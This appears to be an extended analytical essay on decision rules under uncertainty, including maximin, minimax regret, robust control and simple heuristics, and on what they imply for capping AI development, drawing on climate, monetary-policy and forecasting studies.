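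Unlike maximin and minimax regret, the principle of insufficient reason, which gives every state the same probability, violates the rule about listing a state twice. In the original example, equal probabilities give the detailed regime an average of 20, no limit 0 and the cap −5. If an analyst instead describes the hazardous world as four separate scenarios with identical payoffs, those scenarios have a combined probability of 80%, and the cap has the highest average. This change does not affect the choice under maximin or minimax regret.

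Maximin and minimax regret differ in how they respond to new options. Maximin satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so a new option never changes the ranking of the existing ones. Minimax regret satisfies only a weaker condition, that the ranking stays the same if the new option is not the sole best in any state. The reckless option can change the ranking because it is the sole best in the mild world. An option yielding 90 in the mild world and −500 in the hazardous one could not change it, because it would not be the sole best in either.

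Defenders of minimax regret can reply that a regulator has to choose from one actual list of options and gains nothing from being consistent across imaginary lists. If the reckless option is available, rejecting it means society forgoes 100 units in a mild world, which is a real loss. This reply works only if the option is feasible, so it gives no reason to include proposals that no legislature would pass or no company could carry out.

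Maximin has a corresponding weakness, because it responds to things the policy can't affect. Suppose the hazardous world also brings a windfall of 200 units whatever the regulator does. The payoffs there become 100 for no limit, 160 for the detailed regime and 180 for the cap. The worst result for each option now occurs in the mild world, so maximin selects no limit instead of the cap, even though the payoff differences between the policies in each world, and therefore all the regrets, are unchanged. One of Milnor's axioms rules out this sort of switch. Puppe and Schlag find that axiom has little intuitive appeal and replace it with a more familiar independence axiom.

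The windfall also shows that minimax regret can be stricter than maximin. With the windfall, minimax regret still selects the detailed regime, while maximin selects no limit. The original example fits the general description in Cai (2025), *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, which calls maximin "often too conservative" and minimax regret less so.

Puppe and Schlag note that the axioms single out maximin only if the payoffs possible in different states overlap. If everything that could happen in one state is worse than everything that could happen in the others, a criterion that ignored the bad state would also satisfy the axioms. A world in which humanity dies out whatever anyone does would be such a state, so the axioms don't require anyone to base AI policy on it.

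None of these axioms involves simplicity. In the example, the cap's simplicity matters only if it affects the payoffs, such as by making the cap cheaper to enforce. Manski says he knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. A regulator could accept either version of premise 2 and still have no reason to accept premise 3.

### When maximin is a reasonable choice

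The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, thought it suitable only when the chooser can't assign reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), applied these conditions to environmental policy. Most versions of the precautionary principle recommend acting against a grave threat before anyone has established how likely it is. In Gardiner's version, officials should act to avoid the worst case when Rawls's conditions hold and the threat is realistic.

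Gardiner illustrates the idea with two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second looks clearly better, because the extra $50 matters little compared with being shot.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asks how far this reasoning extends to real regulation, including the regulation of AI. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet, because eliminating the worst cases from AI would, Sunstein says, also forgo extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. In the example above, a regulator who adopts the cap must care very little about 90 units of benefit in the mild world. Premise 5, that the losses from false positives are bearable, is much the same condition. Anyone who uses maximin to defend a cap, as Tokson's argument might lead them to do, therefore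 needs premise 5 before maximin applies.

People can also persuade themselves too easily that the conditions hold. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for his principle, and the philosopher Jon Elster made a similar argument about nuclear power. Sunstein says both examples now look "badly out of date". *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects to the principle itself, arguing that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's single rule. If that is right, a regulator can't decide how cautious to be by applying a single precautionary principle.

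### Objections to maximin and the replies

Sunstein discusses four objections to maximin. Phillips-Robins, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, makes some of the same objections and adds others.

One objection is that Gardiner's argument is trivial. If a precaution sacrifices almost nothing, nobody needs a special rule to recommend it, and if it sacrifices a lot, the condition about gains fails. Sunstein accepts most of this and relaxes the condition. He would weigh how much the safer option improves the worst case against how much it gives up, which a regulator can often do without probabilities. Suppose a new technology would bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million a year at worst. A regulator following maximin would ban it, but Sunstein thinks a regulator might reasonably allow it.

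This test gives different results for the two versions of the AI example. In the original, choosing the cap over the detailed regime improves the worst case by 20 units but loses 70 units in the mild world, which is a poor trade. In the version with a catastrophe that only the cap prevents, choosing the cap improves the worst case by 9,980 units for the same 70-unit loss. The argument for maximin is then strong, provided the catastrophe is realistic and the cap would work.

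Critics also say that maximin requires unlimited aversion to risk. Phillips-Robins describes a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious long-term defect that the trials missed. Maximin would keep it off the market. Sunstein replies that the rule applies only where nobody can assign probabilities, and in this case the probability of a defect is known. He concedes that the objection can succeed if experts know the probability lies within some low range, such as 0.02% to 0.05%, because maximin would then ignore how unlikely the danger is.

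Phillips-Robins rejects the reply because he thinks policymakers always act on implied probabilities. Sunstein doesn't deny that an observer could infer probabilities from what regulators do. But he says an observer could also infer them from how his two Labradors react to cars and strangers, and the dogs may still face real uncertainty. This argument answers the claim that uncertainty doesn't exist, but it doesn't show that maximin is a better response to uncertainty than a rough guess at the odds.

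The objection Sunstein takes most seriously is that regulators are rarely in complete ignorance about probabilities and can usually give at least a range. That holds for much of AI policy, but loss of control is closer to the rare cases where Sunstein thinks complete ignorance does occur.

Phillips-Robins's other objections concern what maximin tells an official to do:

- Both action and inaction may lead to catastrophe. AI might destroy humanity, or it might provide a cure for a disease that otherwise kills a great many people. Maximin can still compare the two worst cases if one is clearly worse. If both end in extinction, it can't.
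- No available policy may remove the worst case. An official who applies maximin to pandemics finds that every option leaves some chance of disaster, so they all tie. Minimax regret largely escapes this problem, because it compares what the options would achieve and sets aside losses that none of them can prevent.
- Limiting the principle to realistic threats brings probabilities back in. Someone has to decide how unlikely a threat must be before officials may ignore it. A defender can answer that judging a threat to be above some minimum is easier than estimating its exact probability. This is true, but anyone who can set a minimum can often set a maximum too, and may then be able to use a break-even calculation.

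Maximin is also hard to apply when a society faces many threats at once. Sunstein imagines a society that faces up to 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and up to 1,000 lesser but still very serious hazards, some with a 90% chance of happening. If it followed maximin, it could spend everything on the catastrophes and have nothing left for the hazards that are very likely to occur. An AI regulator who relies on maximin therefore has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't commit the government to equally costly measures against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and every other possible catastrophe of unknown probability.

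Sunstein still concludes that strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability are reasonable when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and AI is one of his examples. He admits that decision theory can't specify the judgement this requires, and calls his closing paragraphs a "(mildly desperate) request for help".

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that the precautionary principle is better based on giving extra weight to bad outcomes, even when the probabilities are known, than on a dislike of unknown probabilities. A regulator could then justify a strict limit on AI without premise 1, and the limit would not lose its justification if forecasts improved. This approach also requires some weighing of probabilities, so a sufficiently remote catastrophe would no longer decide the matter.

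### Benefit-cost analysis as an alternative

Phillips-Robins thinks US agencies should quantify the costs and benefits of policies on catastrophic risk, as they do for ordinary rules. But he gives two reasons why they shouldn't rely on the numbers alone.

Many catastrophes have fat-tailed distributions, in which extreme events are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. The worst pandemics, for example, kill far more people than typical ones. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that under certain assumptions about uncertainty and people's preferences, fat tails make the expected loss from climate change infinite, which implies that society should be willing to give up nearly everything to avoid it. An analyst can prevent this result by capping how bad an outcome can be, for instance by setting a finite value on human extinction, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap.

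Phillips-Robins's other reason is what philosophers call fanaticism, in which a tiny probability of an enormous loss outweighs everything else. Some scientists once suggested that a particle accelerator had a minute chance of destroying the Earth. A benefit-cost analysis that put a large enough value on human survival would have supported banning the machine. Similarly, if the catastrophic loss in the AI example were a billion units instead of 10,000, the cap would beat having no limit at a probability of about one in 11 million.

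Phillips-Robins suggests that analysts give extraordinary claims less credence the larger the claimed effect. A claim that a policy might save billions of lives is more likely to reflect a mistake in the analysis than a claim that it might save ten. He also proposes that agencies provide a separate argument in words whenever the figures depend on a very small chance of a very large loss. This advice is sensible, but someone still has to judge which extreme outcomes to include in the calculation, so benefit-cost analysis shares this problem with maximin and minimax regret.

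### Ranking climate policies by regret

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, applied minimax regret to climate policy, where researchers disagree about the right model but have published many candidates. The models weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the economic damage from warming. The study had four steps:

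1. The researchers combined five scenarios for population, economic growth and emissions, two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions, and five accounts of the damage from warming. This gave 5 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 100 model structures.
2. For each structure, they found the path of emissions cuts with the highest expected welfare, which gave them 100 candidate policies.
3. They tested every policy in every structure. A policy's regret was the gap between its result and that of the policy designed for that structure.
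4. They selected the policy whose largest regret was smallest.

They used ordinary probabilities for uncertain quantities inside each structure, but did not assign probabilities to the structures.

The selected policy eliminates net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. About 80% of the candidate policies do so only after 2050, and 30% only after 2100. Under the selected policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the structures and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all combinations of policy and structure, peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C.

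The policy is strict because emitting too much carbon causes much more regret than emitting too little. An excess of about 500 billion tonnes caused roughly four times as much regret, on average, as an equal shortfall, and the largest regret was about fifteen times as high. The worst cases came mainly from structures in which warming does lasting damage to economic growth, and only one of the five damage accounts works that way. Leaving that account out would probably have produced a less strict policy.

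Rennels and colleagues contrast their result with a policy that gives all 100 structures equal weight and maximises average welfare, which eliminates emissions nearly thirty years later. They also report that minimising average regret gives almost the same path as minimax regret until 2050, and infer that the result doesn't depend much on the form of regret used. But minimising average regret is mathematically the same as maximising average welfare, because the best achievable result in each structure is fixed, so the two methods must choose the same policy from the same list. The gap between the equal-weight policy and the policy with the lowest average regret therefore can't come from a dislike of regret. It probably arises because the equal-weight policy was not one of the 100 candidates, or from details of the computation. A policy outside the list might also have had a smaller maximum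 regret than the one the study selected.

The design does deal with the reckless-option problem, because it compares policies with the best one the researchers could find for each structure. An extra option can't change the ranking of the others unless it beats that benchmark somewhere. An AI regulator could copy this by measuring regret against the best feasible policy in each world, although people would then argue about what is feasible.

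An AI version would be harder to build, since nobody has a comparable set of published models for loss of control. It could also have a bias that Rennels and colleagues acknowledge in part. They had few usable models of the cost of cutting emissions, and their two versions differ only in when large-scale removal of carbon dioxide from the air becomes possible. Worlds in which rapid cuts are extremely expensive would have increased the regret of the strictest policies, but the study included few of them. An AI study with many models of catastrophe and only one or two models of the benefits lost under a cap could favour the cap for the same reason. The climate policies also stay fixed for the whole period, even as people learn which model is right, so the study can't show how much a regulator would gain by starting with a limit and revising it later.

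## Working out whether robustness calls for more restriction or less

In the climate study by Rennels and colleagues, the robust policy was also a strict one. The same may not hold for AI, because robustness can also call for a milder policy, depending on which part of the model might be wrong. Robust control is the design of policies that still perform acceptably when the model behind them is wrong within stated bounds, and it helps explain when robustness leads to a stricter policy and when to a milder one.

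### How robust control works

A car's cruise control shows the parts of a robust control problem:

- The controlled system is the car. The controller adjusts the throttle, which is its instrument, while hills and wind disturb the speed.
- The nominal model is the engineer's best description of the car, such as a weight of 1,500 kilograms and a known engine response.
- The error set contains every way in which the engineer allows the model to be wrong. The car might weigh anything from 1,300 to 2,000 kilograms, for example.
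- The engineer applies maximin to these errors, judging each possible controller by how it performs under the worst error in the set.

The resulting guarantee covers only the errors in the set, so the cruise control might still fail when the car is towing a heavy trailer.

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted the method to economic policy. In *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, they consider a decision-maker who has one preferred model but plans against the worst of a set of models around it. One way to do the calculation is to imagine an adversary who picks the most damaging error but is penalized for large ones. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* explains that a larger penalty shrinks the set of errors the decision-maker guards against. As the penalty grows without limit, the problem becomes the ordinary one, with no doubt about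 the model.

### Doubt about what the instrument does

Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, asked how a policymaker should act when the effect of the policy is uncertain. Suppose inflation will be x points above target if the central bank does nothing, and an action of size u lowers it by bu points. The bank wants to minimise the expected square of the remaining gap, x − bu. If the bank knew that b was 1, the best action would be u = x, which would close the gap.

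Now suppose b has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected squared gap is the square of the average gap plus the variance:

(x − u)² + 0.25u²

The second term grows with u because a larger action makes the result less predictable. The sum is smallest where its derivative, −2(x − u) + 0.5u, is zero, which gives u = x/1.25 = 0.8x. The bank should therefore do 80% of what it would do if it knew the effect. This lowers the expected loss to 0.20x², from 0.25x² at u = x. If the standard deviation were 2, the best action would be only 0.2x.

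Central bankers like this result. The Banque de France quotes Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, comparing it to starting with "a somewhat smaller dose" of a medicine of unknown potency.

The result has exceptions. For example, the instrument might work best when the gap is large. Suppose the gap is also uncertain, with a mean and standard deviation of 1, and has a correlation of 0.5 with b. The covariance is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the best action becomes (1 + 0.25)/1.25 = 1, the same as if the bank knew the instrument's effect.

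Caution can also be counterproductive. Banque de France's *A pitfall of cautiousness* (2024) describes a model in which a cautious central bank ends up acting as much as an incautious one, but with inflation further from its target. If people take time to learn about an inflationary shock, the bank can be cautious at first but not indefinitely. The article also cites Ulf Söderström's finding that a central bank should respond more strongly if it is unsure how long inflation shocks will last.

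### Doubt about the disturbance

If the bank in Brainard's problem is unsure only about x, it should act on its average forecast as though that were certain, however wide the spread. Hansen and Sargent credit this property, called certainty equivalence, to Henri Theil and to Herbert Simon, who also studied heuristics. Certainty equivalence no longer holds in this simple form if the bank plans for the worst case.

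A one-period version of Hansen and Sargent's game shows why. Today's gap is x and a fraction r of it persists, so the next gap will be rx if nobody acts. The policymaker can reduce it by u, with a penalty of u². A policymaker with no doubt about the model minimises (rx − u)² + u². Setting the derivative, −2(rx − u) + 2u, to zero gives the best action, u = rx/2. This closes only half the gap because larger actions carry larger penalties.

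Now an adversary adds an error w to the gap and pays a penalty of 2w². The policymaker chooses u to minimise the following expression, and the adversary chooses w to maximise it:

(rx − u + w)² + u² − 2w²

1. Take u as given and find the adversary's best error. The derivative with respect to w is 2(rx − u + w) − 4w, which is zero when w = rx − u. The adversary doubles whatever gap the policymaker leaves.
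2. Put that error back into the expression. It becomes 4(rx − u)² + u² − 2(rx − u)², or 2(rx − u)² + u².
3. Find the policymaker's best action. The derivative is −4(rx − u) + 2u, which is zero when u = 2/3 of rx.

The policymaker now closes two-thirds of the gap instead of half, because any gap left open could turn out twice as large. A lower penalty calls for even more action, about 0.92 of rx if the penalty is 1.1w² instead of 2w². With a penalty below w², the adversary can make the loss infinite whatever the policymaker does, and the problem has no solution.

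### Comparing the two kinds of doubt

Brainard's policymaker minimises the expected loss, while Hansen and Sargent's guards against the worst case. The next table uses the worst case throughout, to test whether this difference explains why the first policymaker does less and the second does more. Every row has the same loss as the game above, with rx set to 1.

| What might be wrong | Best action |
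|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 |
| The gap (an adversary with penalty 2w²) | 0.67 |
| The instrument's effect, anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.40 |
| Both of these | 0.67 |
| The instrument's effect, anywhere from −0.5 to 1.5 | 0 |

In the third row, the worst case is an effect of 0.5. The policymaker minimises (1 − 0.5u)² + u² and does less, because a weak instrument achieves less for the same penalty. In the last row, the action might make the gap larger, so doing nothing has the best worst case, however large the gap is. The answer can therefore reverse depending on which part of the model is in doubt, even when the criterion stays the same. *Policymaking under uncertainty* supports this. It applies robust control to a variant of Brainard's problem and again recommends gradual action, but shows that robust control can call for aggressive action in other simple models.

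Doubt about the instrument sometimes calls for more action. If its expected effect were 2 and the true effect could be anywhere from 1 to 3, the best action would rise from 0.4 to 0.5, because the policymaker would need to use more of the instrument in case it turned out weaker than expected.

### The same calculation for an AI limit

For AI, u is the strictness of the limit and u² is the benefit people lose because of it. The gap rx is the harm the regulator expects if nobody restricts development, and w is harm the regulator's model leaves out, such as a dangerous ability that nobody tested for. The effect b is the harm that each unit of strictness prevents. For a compute cap, b is small if training becomes much more efficient, and negative if development shifts to less careful companies.

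Uncertainty about how dangerous AI is concerns the gap, and it leads a regulator who plans for the worst case to set a stricter limit. Uncertainty about what a cap would do concerns b, and it usually favours a milder limit, or no limit if the cap might backfire.

Opponents of a cap need more than the last row of the table to make their case, though, because it rules out any cap that might backfire, even one with a 99% chance of working. A regulator who minimises expected loss would be less cautious. In Brainard's problem with a standard deviation of 2, the instrument has about a 31% chance of making matters worse if its effect follows a bell curve, yet the best action is still 0.2 of the full response. An opponent who plans for the worst case about the cap but uses ordinary odds for the danger has to justify treating the two differently.

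The correlation between the danger and the effect of the limit could matter a great deal. If the most dangerous systems need the most computation, a compute cap works best where the danger is greatest, and doubt about its effect is a weaker reason to hold back. If the danger is greatest when training needs little computation, the cap works worst where it is most needed, and the correlation is negative. In the earlier example, a correlation of −0.5 would lower the best action from 0.8 to 0.6.

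Squared losses are also a poor fit for AI. They treat doing too much and doing too little as equally bad, whereas a catastrophe could do far more harm than an overly strict rule. When losses are lopsided in this way, uncertainty about the danger can justify a stricter limit even for a regulator who minimises expected loss. And if companies expect the regulator to be timid at first, they may build data centres that make a tighter limit more expensive later, which resembles the Banque de France's objection to caution.

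### Whether robust controllers are simple

None of these calculations gives a reason to prefer a simple rule. Engineers can design robust controllers that are very complicated.

From the 1960s, engineers designed many controllers by minimising an expected squared loss. If such a controller can measure the full state of the system exactly, it has a guaranteed safety margin. The system stays stable if it responds to the controls at least half as strongly as the model predicts, with no upper limit. But the controller usually has to estimate the state from noisy measurements, and in 1978 the engineer John Doyle proved with a small counterexample that the margin is then no longer guaranteed.

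Doyle's system has two state variables, one control and one measurement. Let m be the true strength of the system's response divided by the strength in the model, so that m = 1 if the model is right. Two further numbers, d and f, depend on the assumed noise and on how heavily the designer penalises errors. The system can be stable only if

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

which means that m must be less than 1 + 1/(df). In one simple case df is about 18, so a response only 6% stronger than predicted makes the system unstable. The designer's choices can make df as large as anyone likes. At 10,000, an error of about 0.01% is enough. Another condition limits how weak the response can be.

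The controller in this example is optimal for its model, but that doesn't protect it if the model is slightly wrong. Regulators also have to infer danger from imperfect measurements, so the result is a useful warning against tuning an AI rule closely to one model. But the proof concerns linear systems with continuous feedback, so it doesn't show that detailed AI rules are fragile.

A much simpler controller, which reacts only to the measurement and its rate of change, does better on this point. An engineer can tune it to keep Doyle's system stable whenever m is above 1/3, but it then overreacts to noise.

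Engineers also developed more sophisticated methods, such as H-infinity control, which limits the largest factor by which a system can amplify a disturbance at any frequency. The standard method produces a controller with as many state variables as the model of the system, plus those the engineer adds to describe the disturbances and goals. If the model has 20 state variables and the engineer adds 6, the controller has 26. Engineers often simplify such a controller afterwards and then have to check that it is still robust.

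### Testing monetary rules across rival models

The best evidence that simple rules are robust comes from central banking, where economists have several rival models of the same economy. *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 1998) tests rules for setting the US interest rate in four models. The smallest treats all spending as a single quantity, while the Federal Reserve staff's model divides it into 17 components.

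Their simple rules had three parameters. They set the interest rate using its previous value, average inflation over the past year, and the output gap (the percentage by which output differs from its sustainable level). The complicated rules had 8 or 12 parameters and added information such as earlier inflation rates and separate types of spending. For each model, Levin and colleagues looked for the rules that best stabilised inflation and output without making the interest rate too volatile. They then tested rules tuned to one model in the others.

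The complicated rules gained little even in the models they were built for. In one small model, the 8-parameter rules did almost exactly as well as the 3-parameter rules, and in another the 12-parameter rules did somewhat better. Williams (1999), in *Simple Rules for Monetary Policy*, also found only trivial gains from complexity in a large Federal Reserve model. *Historical Performance of Rule-Like Monetary Policy* (2023) describes a later study by Levin, Wieland and Williams, in which rules based on forecasts had no substantial advantage over simple rules based on outcomes.

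Levin and colleagues took two simple rules from the Federal Reserve staff's model and tested them in the other three models. In two of those models, losses were at most about 5% higher than under the best simple rule. In the third, they were 16% and 29% higher. The complicated rules, when tuned to a different model, came fairly close to the best simple rules in two of the other models but did much worse in one.

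In their abstract, Levin and colleagues write that complicated rules "typically perform poorly in the other models". One bad result out of three doesn't support such strong wording, and the body of the paper calls these rules only "somewhat less robust". The comparison is also imperfect, because the simple and complicated rules started from different models.

Some simple rules failed badly. Levin and colleagues tested two three-parameter rules that other economists had designed for a model outside the four. In one model, the standard deviation of the output gap under these rules was more than 20 percentage points, compared with 2.4 in US data for 1980 to 1995. The rules used the same kinds of information as the successful ones but put very little weight on output and too much on the previous interest rate.

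#### Models that disagree more

Sargent suggested that the encouraging results might reflect how similar the four models were. Levin and Williams (2003), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, therefore chose three models that disagree more sharply. In one, expectations about the future determine inflation and output, in another only the past matters, and the third combines the two. Levin and Williams used 12 combinations of policy goals that put different weights on stable output and stable interest rates.

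Using fewer parameters did not protect against relying on the wrong model. Rules tuned to the forward-looking model destabilised the backward-looking economy in all 12 cases, whether they were simple rules with three parameters or fully optimal for their own model. Among rules tuned to the mixed model, the simple ones destabilised it in 7 of the 12 cases and the fully optimal ones in 4.

Levin and Williams then looked for three-parameter rules with the lowest average loss across all three models. If the policymaker cared about output as well as inflation, the average loss was 14% to 24% above what the best rule for each model could achieve. They suggested that a loss 25% or even 50% above the best achievable might be satisfactory. For comparison, they calculated that the loss in the 1970s was about 125% higher than in the 1990s.

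Levin and Williams also tried six parameters, which lowered the range only slightly, to between 13% and 21%. Three parameters were therefore enough, but the extra ones did no harm once they had tuned the rule to all three models. The robustness seems to have come mainly from using several models. This weakens premise 3, the claim that simple rules are more robust than detailed ones.

The three-parameter compromise rules also worked tolerably in five other models, where their losses were 3% to 68% above the best possible. But if the policymaker cared only about inflation and steady interest rates, no simple rule was robust. The average loss in the original three models was 57% to 75% above the best possible, and in one of the five other models the loss reached 200%.

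Minimising the largest loss across the three models gave a worse compromise. The mixed model had high losses under every rule, so this method fitted the rule closely to that model. As a result, losses in the backward-looking model were 74% to 116% above the best, even when output mattered. Minimax regret subtracts the losses that no rule could avoid, so it might have prevented this problem.

Levin and Williams explain the results by what they call fault tolerance. They change one weight in a rule at a time and see how quickly the loss rises in each model. A good compromise exists only if the models share a region where losses stay low. An AI regulator could vary the strictness of a cap in the same way and look for a level that is not a serious mistake under any plausible model. Simplifying the rule won't create such a level if none exists.

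#### What carries over to AI

The successful monetary rules are simple formulas that change the interest rate every quarter in response to the economy. A fixed compute cap doesn't respond to conditions, so the closest AI counterpart would be a limit that moved according to a formula, perhaps based on the length of task that models can complete. Milton Friedman's fixed growth rate for the money supply is more like a permanent cap, but neither study tested it for the United States.

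Monetary rules also benefit from slow-moving data. Levin and colleagues found that using figures a quarter old did little damage, because inflation and output change gradually. AI capabilities can change a great deal in a quarter. A central bank can also correct a mistake after inflation rises, but an AI regulator might not get that chance after a catastrophe.

### Choosing the errors to guard against

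Even when the mathematics is correct, a robustness argument can go wrong if someone chooses the error set to produce the policy they already wanted. An advocate of strict limits could use the one-period game with a penalty of 1.1w² and recommend 92% of the full response. An opponent could let the effect of the limit range from −0.5 to 1.5 and recommend no response.

The set can also be too narrow by mistake. Levin and Williams discuss a study in which Marc Giannoni used statistical estimates of the uncertainty in the forward-looking model's parameters. Giannoni recommended interest-rate rules that put even more weight on the previous rate than the optimal rule did. Those rules made the backward-looking economy unstable. They were robust to errors in one model's parameters, but not to the larger error of choosing the wrong model.

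Past data can help set the bounds. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent, in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, ask how well a statistician could tell the preferred model from a wrong one using the available record. The decision-maker need not guard against errors so large that the data would almost certainly have revealed them. Hansen and Sargent, in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, recommend using the probability of picking the wrong model to decide how much robustness is plausible.

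Suppose two models predict averages that differ by one standard deviation of the data. With four independent observations, a statistician who began with no preference would pick the wrong model about 16% of the time, so guarding against that error would be reasonable. With 25 observations, the error rate would be under 1%.

This test works for parts of AI policy that have a long record, such as losses from cybercrime. It helps little with loss of control, because there are no comparable events and so almost any error would be consistent with the data. A regulator then has to justify the bounds by argument, including the bounds on how far the limit itself might fail or backfire, and show how much the recommended strictness changes when the bounds change.

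## Estimating whether a simple rule would predict danger better

Premise 3 is that simple rules are more robust than detailed ones. In the monetary studies, three-parameter rules did well mainly when economists had tuned them to several models at once. Statisticians have a different argument for simplicity, based on a shortage of data. Any limit on AI contains a prediction about which systems would be dangerous, and a regulator has to estimate more settings for a detailed rule from the same few cases.

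### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose a regulator wants to predict how much harm a system will do. Call the actual harm y and write it as f + e. Here f is the average harm done by systems with the same characteristics, and e is noise, meaning everything those characteristics don't explain. The noise averages zero and has variance σ². The regulator's prediction, g, depends on which past cases happen to be on record. Let m be the average of g over all the sets of cases that might have been on record instead. The error is then

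y − g = (f − m) + (m − g) + e

Squaring both sides and averaging gives

expected squared error = (f − m)² + average of (m − g)² + σ²

The products of different terms average to zero, because m − g averages zero by the definition of m, and e averages zero whatever the past records contain.

The term (f − m)² is the squared bias. It is large if the rule is too rigid to fit the truth, however many cases the regulator collects. The average of (m − g)² is the variance, which is large if the prediction depends heavily on which cases happen to be in the data. No rule can reduce σ². Making a rule more flexible usually lowers its bias and raises its variance, so a simple rule predicts better than a more flexible one when it lowers the variance by more than it raises the squared bias.

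*Statistical foundations of ecological rationality* (Brighton, 2020) describes a burglar who committed 15 burglaries in Baltimore County while living at one address. One way to guess the address is to take the average position of the crimes. A more sophisticated method calculates the probability that the burglar lives at each point on the map, assuming that burglars offend less often farther from home. With all 15 locations, the probability map was almost exactly right and the average position was about 1.5 km off. But with random subsets of fewer than nine crimes, the average position was the better guess. It was biased for this burglar, but it varied much less between subsets. The example shows that the ranking can reverse, but it covers only one offender, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

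### Overfitting

A model overfits when it fits chance variation in past data that won't recur. Gigerenzer and Brighton demonstrate this in *Homo Heuristicus* with London's average daily temperatures in 2000. They took random samples of 30 observations and fitted polynomials of rising degree. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line, and each extra degree lets the curve bend once more. The higher the degree, the better the curve fitted the 30 observations. The error in predicting new observations, however, fell until degree 4 and then rose.

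They then invented a place whose true temperature pattern was a polynomial of degree 3, so they could measure bias and variance separately. Curves of degree 1 and 2 were biased because they couldn't take the right shape, while those of degree 3 and above had no bias but had more variance with each added degree. A curve of degree 2 predicted better than one of degree 10, although only the second could have matched the true pattern.

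The simplest rule didn't predict best in the London data, though. A straight line would miss the difference between summer and winter, and the best curve had five coefficients. Anyone who cites overfitting to support a limit based on one number still has to show that one number is enough.

### Take-the-best and tallying

Gigerenzer and his collaborators have studied two heuristics in particular for deciding which of two options scores higher on some measure. They call any indicator that helps with the prediction a cue.

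Take-the-best ranks cues by how often each has been right in the past, and decides using the first one that separates the two options. A regulator comparing the danger of two AI models might first check whether either can give useful help with a biological weapon. If only one can, the regulator judges that model more dangerous and ignores the remaining cues. Tallying counts the cues in favour of each option, weighting them equally. The standard alternative is multiple regression, which finds the weights that best fit past cases and allows for overlap between cues.

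In 1999, Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared these methods on 20 data sets, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. They estimated each method's settings from half the data, tested its predictions on the other half, and repeated this 1,000 times. *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information*, by Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig, lists the average share of correct predictions. The middle column shows the results after the researchers reduced every cue to a yes or no, such as whether a school's writing score was above the median.

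| Method | Yes/no cues | Full cue values |
|---|---|---|
| One cue after another in random order | 65% | – |
| Regression | 68% | 76% |
| Tallying | 69% | – |
| Take-the-best | 71% | 76% |
| Naive Bayes | 73% | – |

With yes/no cues, take-the-best beat regression while consulting an average of 2.4 cues instead of 7.7. Much of that advantage came from reducing the cues to yes or no, which discards information that regression could have used. With full values, the two methods tied. Naive Bayes, which weights every cue by its past record but treats the cues as unrelated, did better than take-the-best with yes/no cues. This suggests that ignoring the relationships between cues helped more than ignoring some of the cues.

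Heuristics did best with very little data. Katsikopoulos and his co-authors repeated the test on 19 of the data sets, using only 2 to 10 cases to estimate the settings. Tallying was best with two cases, and take-the-best with full cue values was best with three to ten. With seven cases, take-the-best was right 74% of the time. Regression with full values did not overtake tallying until it had nine cases.

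Rankings of the leading cues from these small samples were usually wrong, but this had little effect on accuracy. Getting each cue's direction right mattered much more, meaning whether a higher value predicts more or less of the outcome. The estimated direction was right about 60% of the time with two cases and 80% with ten. A regulator with almost no data might therefore do fairly well with a simple rule based on one quantity, if there is good independent reason to believe that danger rises with that quantity.

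### The equal-split portfolio

The most striking case of a simple rule performing about as well as optimisation comes from investment. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for work that included a method of choosing the portfolio with the best combination of average return and risk. An investor who uses it has to estimate each asset's average return, its volatility, and its correlation with every other asset. The simple alternative, dividing the money equally among the assets, requires no estimates.

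In *1/N*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006) compared the equal split with 14 optimising models on seven sets of monthly returns. They measured return relative to risk, the guaranteed return an investor would accept in place of the uncertain one, and the amount of trading. None of the 14 models was consistently better than the equal split.

In one data set of US industry sectors, the best portfolio in hindsight had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38. (The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by its standard deviation.) The equal split achieved 0.19, and Markowitz's method, using only the data available at the time, achieved 0.08. Optimisation could in principle have doubled the equal split's ratio, but errors in the estimates more than cancelled the gain.

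Suppose, for example, that two assets both have a true average return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99, so the best portfolio puts half the money in each. If an investor estimates the first asset's return at 9% instead, Markowitz's method recommends putting 635% of the money into it and short-selling the other for 535%.

Using figures typical of the US stock market, DeMiguel and his co-authors also calculated that Markowitz's method would need more than 3,000 months of data to beat the equal split with a portfolio of 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months with 50. Investors usually have 60 or 120 months. Optimisation should do better if the record is long, the assets are few, and the best portfolio is much better than the equal split. They used the equal split as a benchmark and did not recommend it to investors.

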